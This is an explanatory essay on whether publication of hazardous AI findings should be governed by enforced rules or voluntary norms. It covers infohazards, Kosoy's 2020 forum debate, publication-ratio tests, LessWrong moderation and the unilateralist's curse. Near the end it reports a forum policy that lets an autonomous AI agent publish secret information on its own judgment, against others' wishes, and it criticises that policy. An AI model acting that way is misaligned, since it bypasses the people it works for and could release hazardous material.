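# Enforced rules versus voluntary norms for publishing hazardous AI research

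## What makes an AI finding hazardous, and who can prevent its publication

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publish most of their work openly. They post papers online before journals accept them, and many also release their code. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites two signs of this openness: the community's protest against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal without open access, and the growing number of conferences that ask authors for code and datasets. Openness lets scientists build on one another's results and spreads the benefits widely, but it also makes the results available to people who would use them to do harm. Some researchers also believe that certain results are dangerous even when readers mean well, because they speed up the development of AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

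Some research communities have adopted rules that a third party can enforce. Moderators can delete a post, conference organisers can reject a paper, an employer can dismiss a member of staff, and a prosecutor can bring charges. Other communities rely on norms that authors follow by choice, often with advice from colleagues. The aims of preventing misuse and keeping research open conflict even within a single document. As Whittlestone and Ovadya point out, the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a voluntary statement of principles from 2018, recommends restricting access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. The declaration also states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

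### Information hazards and exfohazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can cause harm but left open how common or serious these harms are, how they compare with the benefits of information, and what anyone should do about them.

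The resulting category is wide enough to include the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, the ending of a film, and whatever a rival job applicant knows that gets him the job. Harm to one party is enough, even if another party gains. Ben Pace was an administrator of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) discuss their work. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (2020), he wrote that he sometimes lists his home address on public event pages so that his friends can find the house, even though this also helps burglars. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore does not settle whether its author should withhold it.

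The broad term also took on two narrower meanings. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), Conjecture complained that people used "infohazard" both for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely once it spreads. The smallpox genome is an example of the second kind, because reading it doesn't harm the reader, but almost everyone would be safer if nobody had it. That same summer, alignment researchers coined "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous when other people learn it.

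The difference matters for consent. A person halfway through a novel may ask her friends not to reveal the ending, but nobody who could use a better way of training AI models asks to be spared the details. Someone else has to decide to withhold them, and that person may have private motives. Participants in the debate over the term raised the case of a leader who has abused his position. On Bostrom's wording, evidence of the abuse is an information hazard because publishing it would harm the leader. A person who claims an exfohazard has to point to a harm to people at large, which others can at least examine. Usage remains unsettled, and Conjecture's policy uses "infohazard" for what others call an exfohazard.

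### Misuse and capability advance

Some AI findings are hazardous because they help people misuse AI. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists generators of fake text and video, software that finds security holes in other software, and a program by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang for detecting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Harm of this sort requires a person with bad intentions, so an assessor can ask how much damage that person could do and how soon, how much skill they would need, and how hard it would be for them to get the hardware and data. Hagendorff adapts these questions from frameworks for dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

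Other findings advance capabilities, meaning that they help developers build more powerful systems. Conjecture, an alignment research company, wrote its policy for these alone. It feared that they would hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual work. Such findings can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Bostrom uses the term "development hazard" for progress in a field that enhances what people can do and so leads to bad consequences, whether or not any particular enemy is ready to exploit it. His main example is the basic research in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, though many of the physicists had entered their profession for the joy of discovery.

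An author whose finding enables misuse can share the details with security experts and keep them from criminals. If the finding instead advances AI capabilities, the readers best placed to do harm are other AI researchers, including those who would review the paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that delaying publication can give defenders time to prepare against misuse, as is common in computer security. Delaying publication of a better training method helps only if safety research advances before the method is published or someone else finds it.

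People also disagree more about whether advancing AI capabilities is a harm. Few would deny that making fraud easier is bad, but many think faster progress in AI is good. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace part of the disagreement over publication to beliefs about the future. A researcher who expects much more dangerous systems soon has more reason to develop habits of restraint now than one who expects them later. Hagendorff notes that convincing fake videos of real people came from many small inventions rather than one decisive paper. In such cases, no single author could prevent the harm by withholding a result.

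### Ideas and artefacts

Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, where specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence are dangerous, from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough for a suitably prepared reader to cause harm. Merely showing that something is possible can help an imitator, who then knows that the effort may succeed.

Hagendorff ranks what a machine learning author can release in eight grades: an idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (a program outlined in simplified notation), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The more an author releases, the less expertise a third party needs to reproduce the result. A trained model consists essentially of its weights, the numbers a neural network acquires in training, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again.

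Authors already choose among these grades, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few laboratories always publish fully runnable systems, and many papers lack the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. Authors can also choose when to publish and to whom. In a staged release, for example, they publish a model in steps and watch for harm between them.

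Artefacts such as code, data and weights are easier to withhold than ideas. A project's files are kept in a repository, and the owner of the server that holds it decides who may open it. Conjecture told its staff to restrict access to whole repositories or projects where possible, because ideas are very hard to keep track of. People can pass on an idea in conversation, and a hint about where to look may be enough for a specialist to work out the rest. Conjecture therefore also presumed that news of its interest in a faster training technique was an infohazard, even if the technique was already in the literature. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An adversary has a vast number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, and anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search.

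Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull and that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Conjecture warned its staff about this effect in cases where they wanted to make public material secret again. Withholding an artefact also achieves little if others supply an equivalent. Hagendorff found in 2019 that institutions such as OpenAI, Facebook and Microsoft were holding back full-size versions of hazardous models while free websites already let anyone generate fake news on any topic.

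### From advice to law

A restriction on publication is an enforced rule if someone other than the author can penalize breaking it, for example by rejecting or removing the paper, or by dismissing or prosecuting the author. It is a voluntary norm if authors follow it by choice and nothing stronger than reputation and trust supports it.

Limits on publication range from advice, the weakest norm, to law, the strongest rule. A colleague giving advice reads the draft in confidence and offers an opinion, which the author may ignore. If an author pledges to show restraint and breaks the pledge, colleagues will trust her less. They may also reward those who pledge, for example with access to unpublished work. Such rewards are called soft enforcement. A forum or conference can make restraint a condition of appearing there, which lets its organisers turn an author away. A contract lets an employer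 act against an author wherever she publishes, but only if she has signed it, while law also binds people who never agreed to it.

The same policy can bind some people more strongly than others. Conjecture asked its employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the penalty for an intentional leak was immediate dismissal. Between Conjecture and other organisations, however, the policy was roughly as binding as a pledge. The company wrote that mutual trust rested mostly on knowing that anyone who leaked agreed secrets would permanently lose their reputation. In a field as small as alignment, that could well hurt more than having a paper rejected, so breaking a voluntary norm can have serious consequences.

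Rules and norms also differ in what they require of an author. Some require her to state the risks of her work but still let the finding appear in full, while others require her to withhold all or part of it. Either requirement can be an enforced rule or a voluntary norm. For example, a conference may reject a paper that lacks a statement of risks, and an author may choose on her own to withhold a dangerous result. Stating risks is no substitute for withholding. A statement of risks may prompt an author to reconsider, but it keeps nothing from readers, and it can create an attention hazard by explaining what the result can be used for.

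In pre-publication review, someone other than the author assesses possible harm before release. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 Google statement that the company reviews research for potential abuse before making it available. The reviewers consider the scale of benefit and harm, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation.

### Seven parties and one training method

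The following parties can stop or delay publication. A preprint server is a website that hosts papers before peer review.

| Party | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Stay silent, delay, publish only a part | Other people can make the same discovery |
| Employer | Forbid disclosure by contract, dismiss, sue | People who have signed nothing |
| Funder | Attach conditions to a grant, stop paying | Work that someone else pays for |
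| Forum | Return a post to drafts, remove it, ban its author | All other websites |
| Preprint server | Refuse or withdraw a paper | Personal pages, code-hosting sites, copies that readers have saved |
| Conference or journal | Reject a paper or demand changes | Versions already public elsewhere |
| State | Classify material, restrict exports, seek an injunction, prosecute | Its own jurisdiction, and findings its officials know about |

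In a hypothetical case, an alignment researcher at a company is studying how neural networks represent what they learn when she finds a training method that halves the computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A developer could train the same model with half the computing power, or use the same computing power as before to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much. Reading about the method harms nobody, but those who consider faster progress dangerous would call it an exfohazard. It could also help safety research, since university groups with small budgets could afford to train and study larger models. The method can be stated in one sentence, and it also exists as a draft paper, as code, and as the weights of a test model.

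The researcher decides first. She can publish what she learned about representations and leave out the speed-up, ask a colleague for advice, or tell nobody. Withholding the method keeps it secret only until another group finds it, and large developers have strong commercial reasons to look. If several colleagues made the discovery with her, any one of them can release it. Groups tend to act too often when each well-meaning member can act alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

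Her employer, if it had rules like Conjecture's, would presume the method hazardous, because code, techniques and theories that train networks faster come first on Conjecture's list. A company that sells AI also has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property to a competitor as an information hazard too. The company could withhold the paper and use the method in its own next model, so that secrecy would slow only its rivals. Whittlestone and Ovadya called for established processes to prevent this sort of conduct, in which laboratories use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

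A funder can intervene before the finding exists. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of research, much as review boards examine biomedical proposals for dangers to human subjects. They concede that this is hard in AI, where much research develops general capabilities with many uses. The researcher's proposal concerned representations, and nobody who read it could have foreseen a cheaper way to train models. A funder could still require grant holders to report unexpected findings like this and consult it before publishing. The threat of losing the next grant would matter less to a researcher on a company salary.

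Suppose that she posts the method on LessWrong. Pace wrote that if someone posted instructions for building a pathogen that could kill at least one per cent of the world's population, he would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk to the author, and put them in touch with people who had thought about such risks. If the author seemed indifferent to the damage, Pace would remove the content. He acknowledged that he could not stop anyone from publishing elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks well in search engines and he did not want such material to be widely accessible. In the same essay he rejected a request to delete a post that criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the coronavirus outbreak. It is unclear whether a training method would meet his standard for removal. He gave no rule on removing insights that advance AI capabilities, but wrote that he had thought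 about redesigning the site so that people could discuss and vet them in private, and that its engineers had thought about features for publishing in stages.

The staff of a preprint server could refuse a hazardous paper if they recognised the hazard, but they might miss it if the paper looked like just another result about efficiency. Even if they refused it, the researcher could put the same file on her own website that afternoon.

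Journal editors have a precedent in biology. Hagendorff recounts that cases such as a 2002 paper on the synthesis of poliovirus led to demands that editors refuse or modify papers whose potential harm outweighs their benefit to society. An editor applying this standard to the training method would need expert reviewers. Those reviewers could use the method themselves, and they would probably see the halved computing bill as the paper's main merit.

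The state can impose the heaviest penalties where its laws cover the material, but to prevent publication, its officials must first know that the method exists. Unless a law requires the researcher or her employer to notify them, they may well learn of it only when it is published, and an injunction at that point would not reach copies on servers abroad. They would have a better chance of stopping the release of the code and weights if these were still on the company's machines.

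## A binding policy or a page of advice: the 2020 dispute among alignment researchers

In 2020 an alignment researcher with a finding like the cheaper training method could find little guidance on whether to publish it. On 21 September, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published a short post, *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (Kosoy, 2020), on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, asking her colleagues to write some. She wrote that AI safety researchers occasionally get results with significant implications for AI capabilities. She thought it unreasonable to expect each of them to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the others, because the decision requires both technical knowledge and some knowledge of how progress in a field tends to go. Organisations concerned with AI risk might already have internal policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate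 them.

Poor coordination can do damage even if every organisation acts reasonably on its own. Kosoy referred to bad Nash equilibria, where nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. For example, two groups might withhold safety results from each other because neither wants to be the only one that shares. She hoped a public debate within the community would lead to a consensus, or at least a range of reasonable policies.

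Kosoy offered questions and constraints rather than answers. In her view, a policy should give criteria for publication and tell authors where to ask for advice. It should also cover how to handle a dangerous result, including who may see it and whether to experiment on it in secret. She expected several tiers of precautions for testing new algorithms, such as limits on computing power, with the tier depending on the algorithm's estimated potential. She also wanted the policy to address rare, extreme situations, since those might have the largest consequences.

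Kosoy did not want secrecy by default. She argued that some results deserve publication even though they bring advanced AI closer, because they make a good outcome more likely. During what she called the midgame, no single group is likely to reach safe AGI by itself, so researchers depend on one another's work and should publish most of their own. In the endgame, one group might reach safe AGI alone, and the incentives for secrecy grow. One commenter thought that GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI had announced a few months before her post, was already a reason to doubt the claim that no group could reach AGI alone.

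### The case for "guidance"

Another commenter supported Kosoy but wanted to replace the word "policy" with "guidance, options, and resources". Moderators can enforce a policy only on their own site, the commenter reasoned, and authors who do not accept it will publish somewhere else. Enforcement therefore cannot keep a finding from the public unless its author agrees to withhold it, so the community has to rely on trust. The commenter wrote that alignment researchers presumably do trust each other, but also that "we have no choice but to trust each other". They thought "guidance" conveyed that attitude better than "policy". The commenter had been improvising decisions about their own posts and said they would be very happy to have such help.

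The step from moderation to trust depends on a prediction about how authors would react, and the commenter gave no evidence for it. Some authors would probably accept a ruling from moderators they respect, even if they would have decided differently. Others would leave and reach fewer readers. The argument also applies only to forums, since an employer can dismiss a member of staff wherever she publishes. Still, the commenter was right that a forum rule can't stop a determined author from publishing elsewhere, even if it keeps a careless one from posting on LessWrong.

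Kosoy conceded that nobody had a way to enforce the policy, and said she had therefore meant it to be entirely voluntary. At most there could be "soft enforcement", in which researchers who pledged to follow the policy would earn somewhat more trust and, with enough trust, gain access to unpublished work and a part in decisions about it. Even then, she said, the rules would leave room for interpretation and personal judgement. By this stage the two were arguing about how definite the advice should be and whether following it should earn a reward, rather than whether to compel anyone.

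Soft enforcement works best on people who want what the group has. An alignment researcher who depends on colleagues' unfinished ideas has a good reason to keep her pledge, but an engineer at a large AI developer with plenty of unpublished results in-house has much less to gain. Each newly trusted person is also one more who could leak. If a withheld method appears in someone else's paper, the group may be unable to tell whether a member passed it on or the other author found it independently. An insincere researcher could make the pledge just to get in, and Kosoy did not say who would decide whether someone was trustworthy enough.

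Members of such a group would also have to agree on what to keep secret. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, considered a researcher who hears an idea from a colleague and finds the colleague's worry about it silly, perhaps because the idea seems wrong or already widely known. Ruthenis argued that she should keep it to herself anyway, because somebody in the field has a roughly correct picture of AI risk that nearly everyone else finds unconvincing. If people guard only what seems dangerous to them, the information that really is dangerous will leak, or researchers will stop talking to anyone outside their own circle. The proposed norm covers only what a person has learned exclusively from other alignment researchers.

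Even so, the norm is demanding. A reader objected that it would give strangers a veto. If Alice tells a colleague about her work and Bob, who is not involved, considers it hazardous, the colleague must stay silent. Some people in the field regard almost everything as hazardous, so a strict reading would prevent most conversation. The reader was willing to keep any secret on request, which is a much narrower promise.

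*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post, rejects secrecy almost completely. It holds that anyone who knows a supposed infohazard, and strongly suspects that at least one other person knows it, is morally obliged to broadcast it after some kind of responsible disclosure to local government. It calls people who act this way "infopandoras" and those who keep secrets "infohoarders", and predicts that the two groups will find it extremely hard to coordinate. A group that relies on soft enforcement can refuse to tell an avowed infopandora anything, but it cannot stop her from broadcasting a hazard she discovers herself.

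### Who has to be consulted

Another commenter in Kosoy's thread argued that anyone with a stake in the guidelines has to take part in writing them, because guidelines pushed from outside make researchers defensive about their work and may do more harm than good. The commenter also pointed to an extensive literature on hazardous information in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons research. Kosoy replied that she had in mind a debate among alignment researchers, so nobody would be pushing from outside. She said the literature seemed potentially valuable, but that from a quick look it did not offer concrete guidelines and procedures.

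That did not satisfy the commenter, who thought it unwise for alignment researchers to agree among themselves what to withhold from the public without input from the wider AI research community, since other people did most of the work in the field. The commenter wanted individuals and organisations to make their own decisions for now, while a much broader discussion took place about how the world should handle unsafe machine learning.

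Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research, and that other alignment researchers might use them too. The wider AI community did not share her assumptions about risk, and she believed that most of what it was doing was "actively harmful". She did not expect its members to accept her guidelines and was mostly uninterested in their input. They were also the people she wanted to withhold results from. She wrote that creating guidelines the whole field would accept was a different challenge, which somebody else should take on.

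Both positions make sense for the kind of guidelines each person had in mind. People who restrict only their own publications need nobody's permission, and it would be odd for them to consult the readers they want to keep a result from. But such a rule covers only a small part of the hazardous work. It would not bind an industrial laboratory that found the cheaper training method for itself. To go further, alignment researchers would need the cooperation of the people Kosoy did not want to consult, and news of a private agreement to keep things from them would be unlikely to make them more willing.

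Someone in the thread suggested a smaller step that needed neither kind of agreement, a web page of tools and resources for thinking about AI-related infohazards. The page could list trusted people with an open offer to discuss drafts and give feedback in confidence, and link to articles and guidelines, without endorsing any particular approach. The commenter expected it to be helpful, uncontroversial and feasible. Such a page would help worried authors who do not know whom to ask, but it would not stop authors who are not worried or who ignore the feedback they receive.

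### Writing rules for results that nobody has foreseen

Even researchers who agreed on everything else would have to describe in advance the findings they meant to withhold. The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Kosoy doubted that anyone could. Writing such a policy requires listing all the relevant categories of result and deciding what to do with each, but a new insight is almost by definition unexpected. The commenter therefore preferred to judge each case on its details, which forecasters call the inside view, rather than treat it as one of a general class, which they call the outside view.

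The same commenter made one exception, saying that a policy should tell authors to talk to a few senior people before deciding whether to publish. This step is an improvement because it stops the person with the laxest standards in an organisation from determining what gets out, but the organisation with the laxest standards still does. The commenter also noted that organisations that worry about each other's standards may become defensive about sharing anything, including results that matter for safety.

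The commenter also saw options between full publication and full secrecy. Many public AI papers have only a handful of citations, and too many appear for anyone to read them all. An author with a mildly worrying result could seek that obscurity by publishing without publicity, or under a pseudonym and without any mention by her employer. Colleagues could still find the paper and work on it. The commenter argued that somebody is more likely to develop the dangerous part as more people work on the topic, so an author who avoids attention and gets to know everyone in the area has some chance of stepping in before that happens.

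Other participants found weaknesses in this plan. A new method of comparing writing styles could reveal many pseudonymous authors at once, and their use of pseudonyms would then draw attention to the papers (the Streisand effect). Another participant suspected that papers with five citations get most of them from people who already know the author. If so, publishing such papers does little to attract collaborators, and researchers who want feedback could get it in better ways. This supports the private channels that the supporters of guidance wanted, since authors who can find advice and collaborators privately have less reason to publish.

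One reply tried to show that advance guidelines were possible after all. It proposed to keep an evolving list of the ingredients still missing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, and to grade each new result in three respects:

| What to grade | From least to most dangerous |
|---|---|
| Progress towards a missing ingredient | Relevant but clearly insufficient; might be sufficient; plausibly a full solution |
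| Concreteness | Abstract idea; impractical method; practical method |
| Originality | Synthesis of ideas in the field; improvement on such an idea; application of an idea from outside; completely out of the blue |

The training method from the hypothetical case would get the highest grade for concreteness, since it works, and probably a middling one for originality. Its grade for progress depends on whether cheap computing power counts as a missing ingredient, which researchers disagree about. The reply's author saw two further problems. A good list of missing ingredients could itself be an infohazard, because it would show other developers what to look for, but a secret list would be hard to debate or distribute. A new result might also change the list. The author accepted that guidelines cannot replace judgement of individual cases, and claimed only that they could direct attention to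 the right considerations.

Two years later, Conjecture published its internal policy and thanked Kosoy, among others, for comments. It noted that very few posts had tried to turn the discussion into something organisations and individuals could follow.

### Comparing a result with the rest of the world's research

The most precise proposal in the thread was a test for whether an author should publish a particular result. The commenter who proposed it represented the world's progress in capabilities and in alignment as two numbers, each with a threshold. Somebody builds AGI when capabilities reach their threshold, and the outcome is good if alignment has reached its own by then and bad otherwise. The commenter also assumed that nobody knows where the thresholds are and that the author's contribution is small compared with everyone else's. Under these assumptions, the commenter concluded,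 she should publish only if her result has a higher ratio of alignment to capability progress than all future research taken together.

A result that advances capabilities brings AGI closer and so leaves less time for everyone else's alignment work. Suppose a result adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability, and the rest of the world produces *r* units of alignment for each unit of capability. Publishing adds *a* units of alignment directly, but the world then needs *c* fewer units of its own capability research to reach AGI, and loses the *rc* units of alignment that would have accompanied them. The net gain is *a* − *rc*, which is positive only if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*.

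Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world produces 100 units of capability and 20 of alignment each year, a ratio of 0.2, and that AGI is 1,000 units of capability away. The researcher in the hypothetical case can publish only what she learned about how networks represent information, or she can publish the training method as well.

| What she publishes | Capability | Alignment | Ratio | AGI arrives in | Total alignment by then |
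|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 10 years | 200 |
| Representations only | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 9.95 years | 201 |
| Representations and training method | 25 | 3 | 0.12 | 9.75 years | 198 |

If she publishes only the findings on representations, the rest of the world supplies 995 units of capability and 199 of alignment, and her two units bring the alignment total to 201. This version passes even though it contains more capability than alignment progress and brings AGI about 18 days closer. The full paper contains more alignment progress but fails, because AGI arrives three months sooner and the world loses five units of alignment work while gaining her three. One extra unit changes the outcome only if the alignment threshold lies between 200 and 201, but nobody knows where the threshold is, so each extra unit makes success slightly more likely.

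Kosoy accepted the test for a single result but objected that researchers produce many. A group might publish one result a year, usually with a ratio of alignment to capability far above the rest of the world's, and then get one that is only barely above it. Under the test, the group would publish this result, but Kosoy argued that it would do better to hold it back. Suppose the group normally adds 10 units of alignment and 5 of capability each year, bringing the world's total to 30 units of alignment and 105 of capability, a ratio of about 0.29. The unusual result adds one unit of alignment and four of capability, a ratio of 0.25, which is above the rest of the world's 0.2. But publishing it brings AGI four units closer, and at the combined rate, four units of capability would have come with 1.14 units of alignment. The group would therefore lose more alignment than it gained, partly because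 it would have less time for its own better work.

A group could correct for this by counting its own future research in the comparison. Kosoy noted that this makes the test confusingly self-referential, because the standard for publishing one result depends on which others the group will publish. The correction is negligible for a group that contributes very little, but it could be considerable in alignment, where a group too small to affect the overall pace of AI might still do a noticeable share of the safety work.

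Her second objection concerned luck. In the simple model, a result with exactly the average ratio does no harm, because it only moves everything forward. Kosoy suggested treating the world's research as a random walk, in which each step varies around an average direction. If the average direction leads to failure, success depends on some steps turning out unusually well, and a result that uses up steps makes that less likely.

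Suppose that success requires 230 units of alignment and the world is on course for 200. Alignment progress averages 20 units a year with a standard deviation of 10, and each year is independent and normally distributed. Over ten years, the chance of making up the missing 30 units is about 17%. If someone publishes a result equal to five average years of progress, with 500 units of capability and 100 of alignment, the expected shortfall is still 30 units. But only five years remain for above-average progress to close the gap, so the chance falls to about 9%. For someone who thinks the world is on course for success, publishing the same result improves the odds, because it leaves less time for bad luck. Two researchers could therefore agree on how much a paper would advance capability and alignment but disagree about publishing it, because one is more pessimistic about AI in general.

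The test's result also depends on what the author is unsure of. Suppose she knew both thresholds, 1,000 units of capability and 500 of alignment, but not how productive future research would be. The world would need to average 0.5 units of alignment per unit of capability. Publishing the findings on representations would leave 498 units of alignment to find within 995 of capability, a slightly harder task, so the version that passed the original test would fail. The calculation also assumes that alignment progress can be added up. If a safe design needs five separate problems solved, four solutions may be of little use without the fifth.

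Nobody has a way to measure these units. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a later forum post, sets out a similar ratio but calls hard numbers "essentially impossible to conjure". It adds that people's intuitions about important ideas are rarely honest, let alone correct, and that one person's analysis is no evidence that publication is safe. The test is still useful because it makes an author consider what her result does for capabilities as well as for safety, and compare it with the work others would have done in the time her result takes away. It would not work as a rule for moderators to enforce, because an author who wanted to publish could always choose numbers that let her.

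### What LessWrong's moderators can do

In March 2020, six months before Kosoy's post, Ben Pace described the standard he would apply as a moderator. If someone posted instructions for a deadly pathogen, he would return the post to drafts, talk to the author, and remove it only if the author seemed indifferent to the harm. Returning a post to drafts is easy to reverse, leaves the author with her text, and gives her a chance to explain why the moderator is wrong. Pace expected that she might reasonably disagree.

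Pace could be firm about pathogens because he thought specialists already agreed on what to suppress. According to *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, people who work on catastrophic biological risks agree on suppressing two kinds of information: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses in existing systems that an adversary could attack now. He knew of no similar agreement about any other kind of information. The replies to Kosoy show that AI researchers had no such consensus about findings that advance capabilities.

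Pace wrote his essay in response to a harder case, a request to delete the post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He reasoned that the post might spread widely and convince people that the agency was incompetent, so that they later broke a quarantine and some of them died. He accepted that this would be severe, but thought that only the danger of an existential catastrophe could justify silencing a discussion because of its consequences. He weighed this harm against the criticism's value to people deciding how to protect themselves, and the chance that public pressure during a crisis would improve the agency. A critic of the post answered that the real issue was the forum's standards, since the post contained factual errors and told uninformed readers to disregard the agency's advice.

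Pace also tried to think of coronavirus content that he would remove, and settled on articles explaining how to escape a mass quarantine. He later added a note withdrawing the example, saying that people might give such advice because they distrusted the government, as some protesters did, and that he would need to think more before he was confident in a rule. This supports the doubt about rules written in advance, since an experienced moderator who had by his own count spent hundreds of hours on information hazards could not state a firm rule for his own example.

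Pace admitted that removal is limited because authors can write elsewhere, and the commenter in Kosoy's thread argued for guidance from the same premise. Pace still thought removal worthwhile because LessWrong ranks highly in search results. Removal helps against a casual reader with bad intentions, who may never find a copy on another site. It helps less against a specialist who already knows what to search for, and specialists are the readers who matter most for a new training method.

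The best-known deletion on LessWrong went badly. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. On this reasoning, reading the argument put the reader at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. People discussed it on other websites instead, where it became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Journalists eventually wrote about it, and the ban became a large part of the story. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not believed the argument, but objected to anyone publishing an idea that they themselves believed would harm its readers.

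The deletion kept the argument off LessWrong for a time, but far more people heard of it than would probably have read the original post. The case is weak evidence about AI findings in general, because a story about a vengeful machine appeals to people with no technical background, while few journalists would be interested in a more efficient training method. Successful deletions also go unnoticed, so the famous cases make moderation look worse than it is. Yudkowsky's public ban gave outsiders something to talk about. Moderators give them much less when they quietly return a post to drafts and talk to its author in private, provided that the author cooperates.

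LessWrong has since written a rule that favours disclosure. *LLM acceptable use policy*, an essay arguing that forums should treat pasted AI text as spam, dates LessWrong's policy on text written by large language models to 24 March 2025. The policy required an autonomous AI agent, in nearly all cases, to work with a human who put substantial thought into a post and vouched for it. However, an agent could post without a human collaborator if it had information that was not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially increase the probability of a good future for humanity. The agent could publish such information "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret".

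The policy told agents to contact a moderator if they were unsure whether the exception covered them or whether their information would do good. The moderators wrote that the exception was more likely to apply to an agent that was the only copy of itself, was at or beyond the limit of known AI capabilities, and was unknown to the public. A secret system inside a company would fit that description, so the exception resembles protection for whistleblowers. It also leaves the first decision to the agent and doesn't require anyone else to assess the danger beforehand. An agent that was mistaken about the benefits could publish a hazardous training method in good faith, and the moderators would have to decide what to do after the post was public.

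## The argument for binding rules: one author can undo the restraint of all the others

If one author publishes a hazardous finding in good faith, everyone else who knew of it and kept quiet has done so for nothing. This is the main argument for binding rules, and it has five premises:

1. Some findings do net harm when someone publishes them.
2. Several people hold the same finding, or soon will.
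3. Each of them may misjudge its effects.
4. Nobody can reverse publication.
5. A rule would bind the people who misjudge.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A paper on how AI can be misused can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a framework for judging which group gains more. It covers mainly deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper that helps misusers more might still be worth publishing.

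Attackers gain little from a paper if they cannot use its result or would have discovered it themselves. Those who gain most have enough skill to apply the result but too little to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the author releases. Code matters most to people with modest skills, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, while trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training.

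Publication also does little for defenders who already know what it reveals. Otherwise, its benefit to them depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

Software flaws score well on these questions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Door locks score worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a key that opens a single door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Knowledge of uranium enrichment scores worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

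AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these carry over. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. In tests with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector had many of them to train on. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and could probably make a discovery themselves even if nobody published it.

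Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They argued from examples rather than measurements, but the premise requires only that some findings do net harm. A moderator would still need to identify those findings.

The framework fits the cheaper training method from the hypothetical case less well, because that method can do harm without an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested extending their questions to careless users. In that case, the main defence is to make the technology itself safe. For the training method this means alignment research, so the author must again compare how much her paper helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities.

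Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same result. Two master's students had used replication to argue that OpenAI's partial release of its language model GPT-2 was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This stops several groups from each using the others to justify publishing. But an author who withholds a result alone may delay its publication by only a few weeks and lose the credit for her discovery. Her restraint achieves much more if others do the same, and a rule is one way to make sure that they do.

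### The unilateralist's curse

A finding may be published when it should not be, even if everyone who holds it wants the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled *n* people who can each take an action alone. Each person estimates the action's unknown true value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

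Suppose the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. One person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, it rises quickly:

| People who hold the finding | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
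| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |

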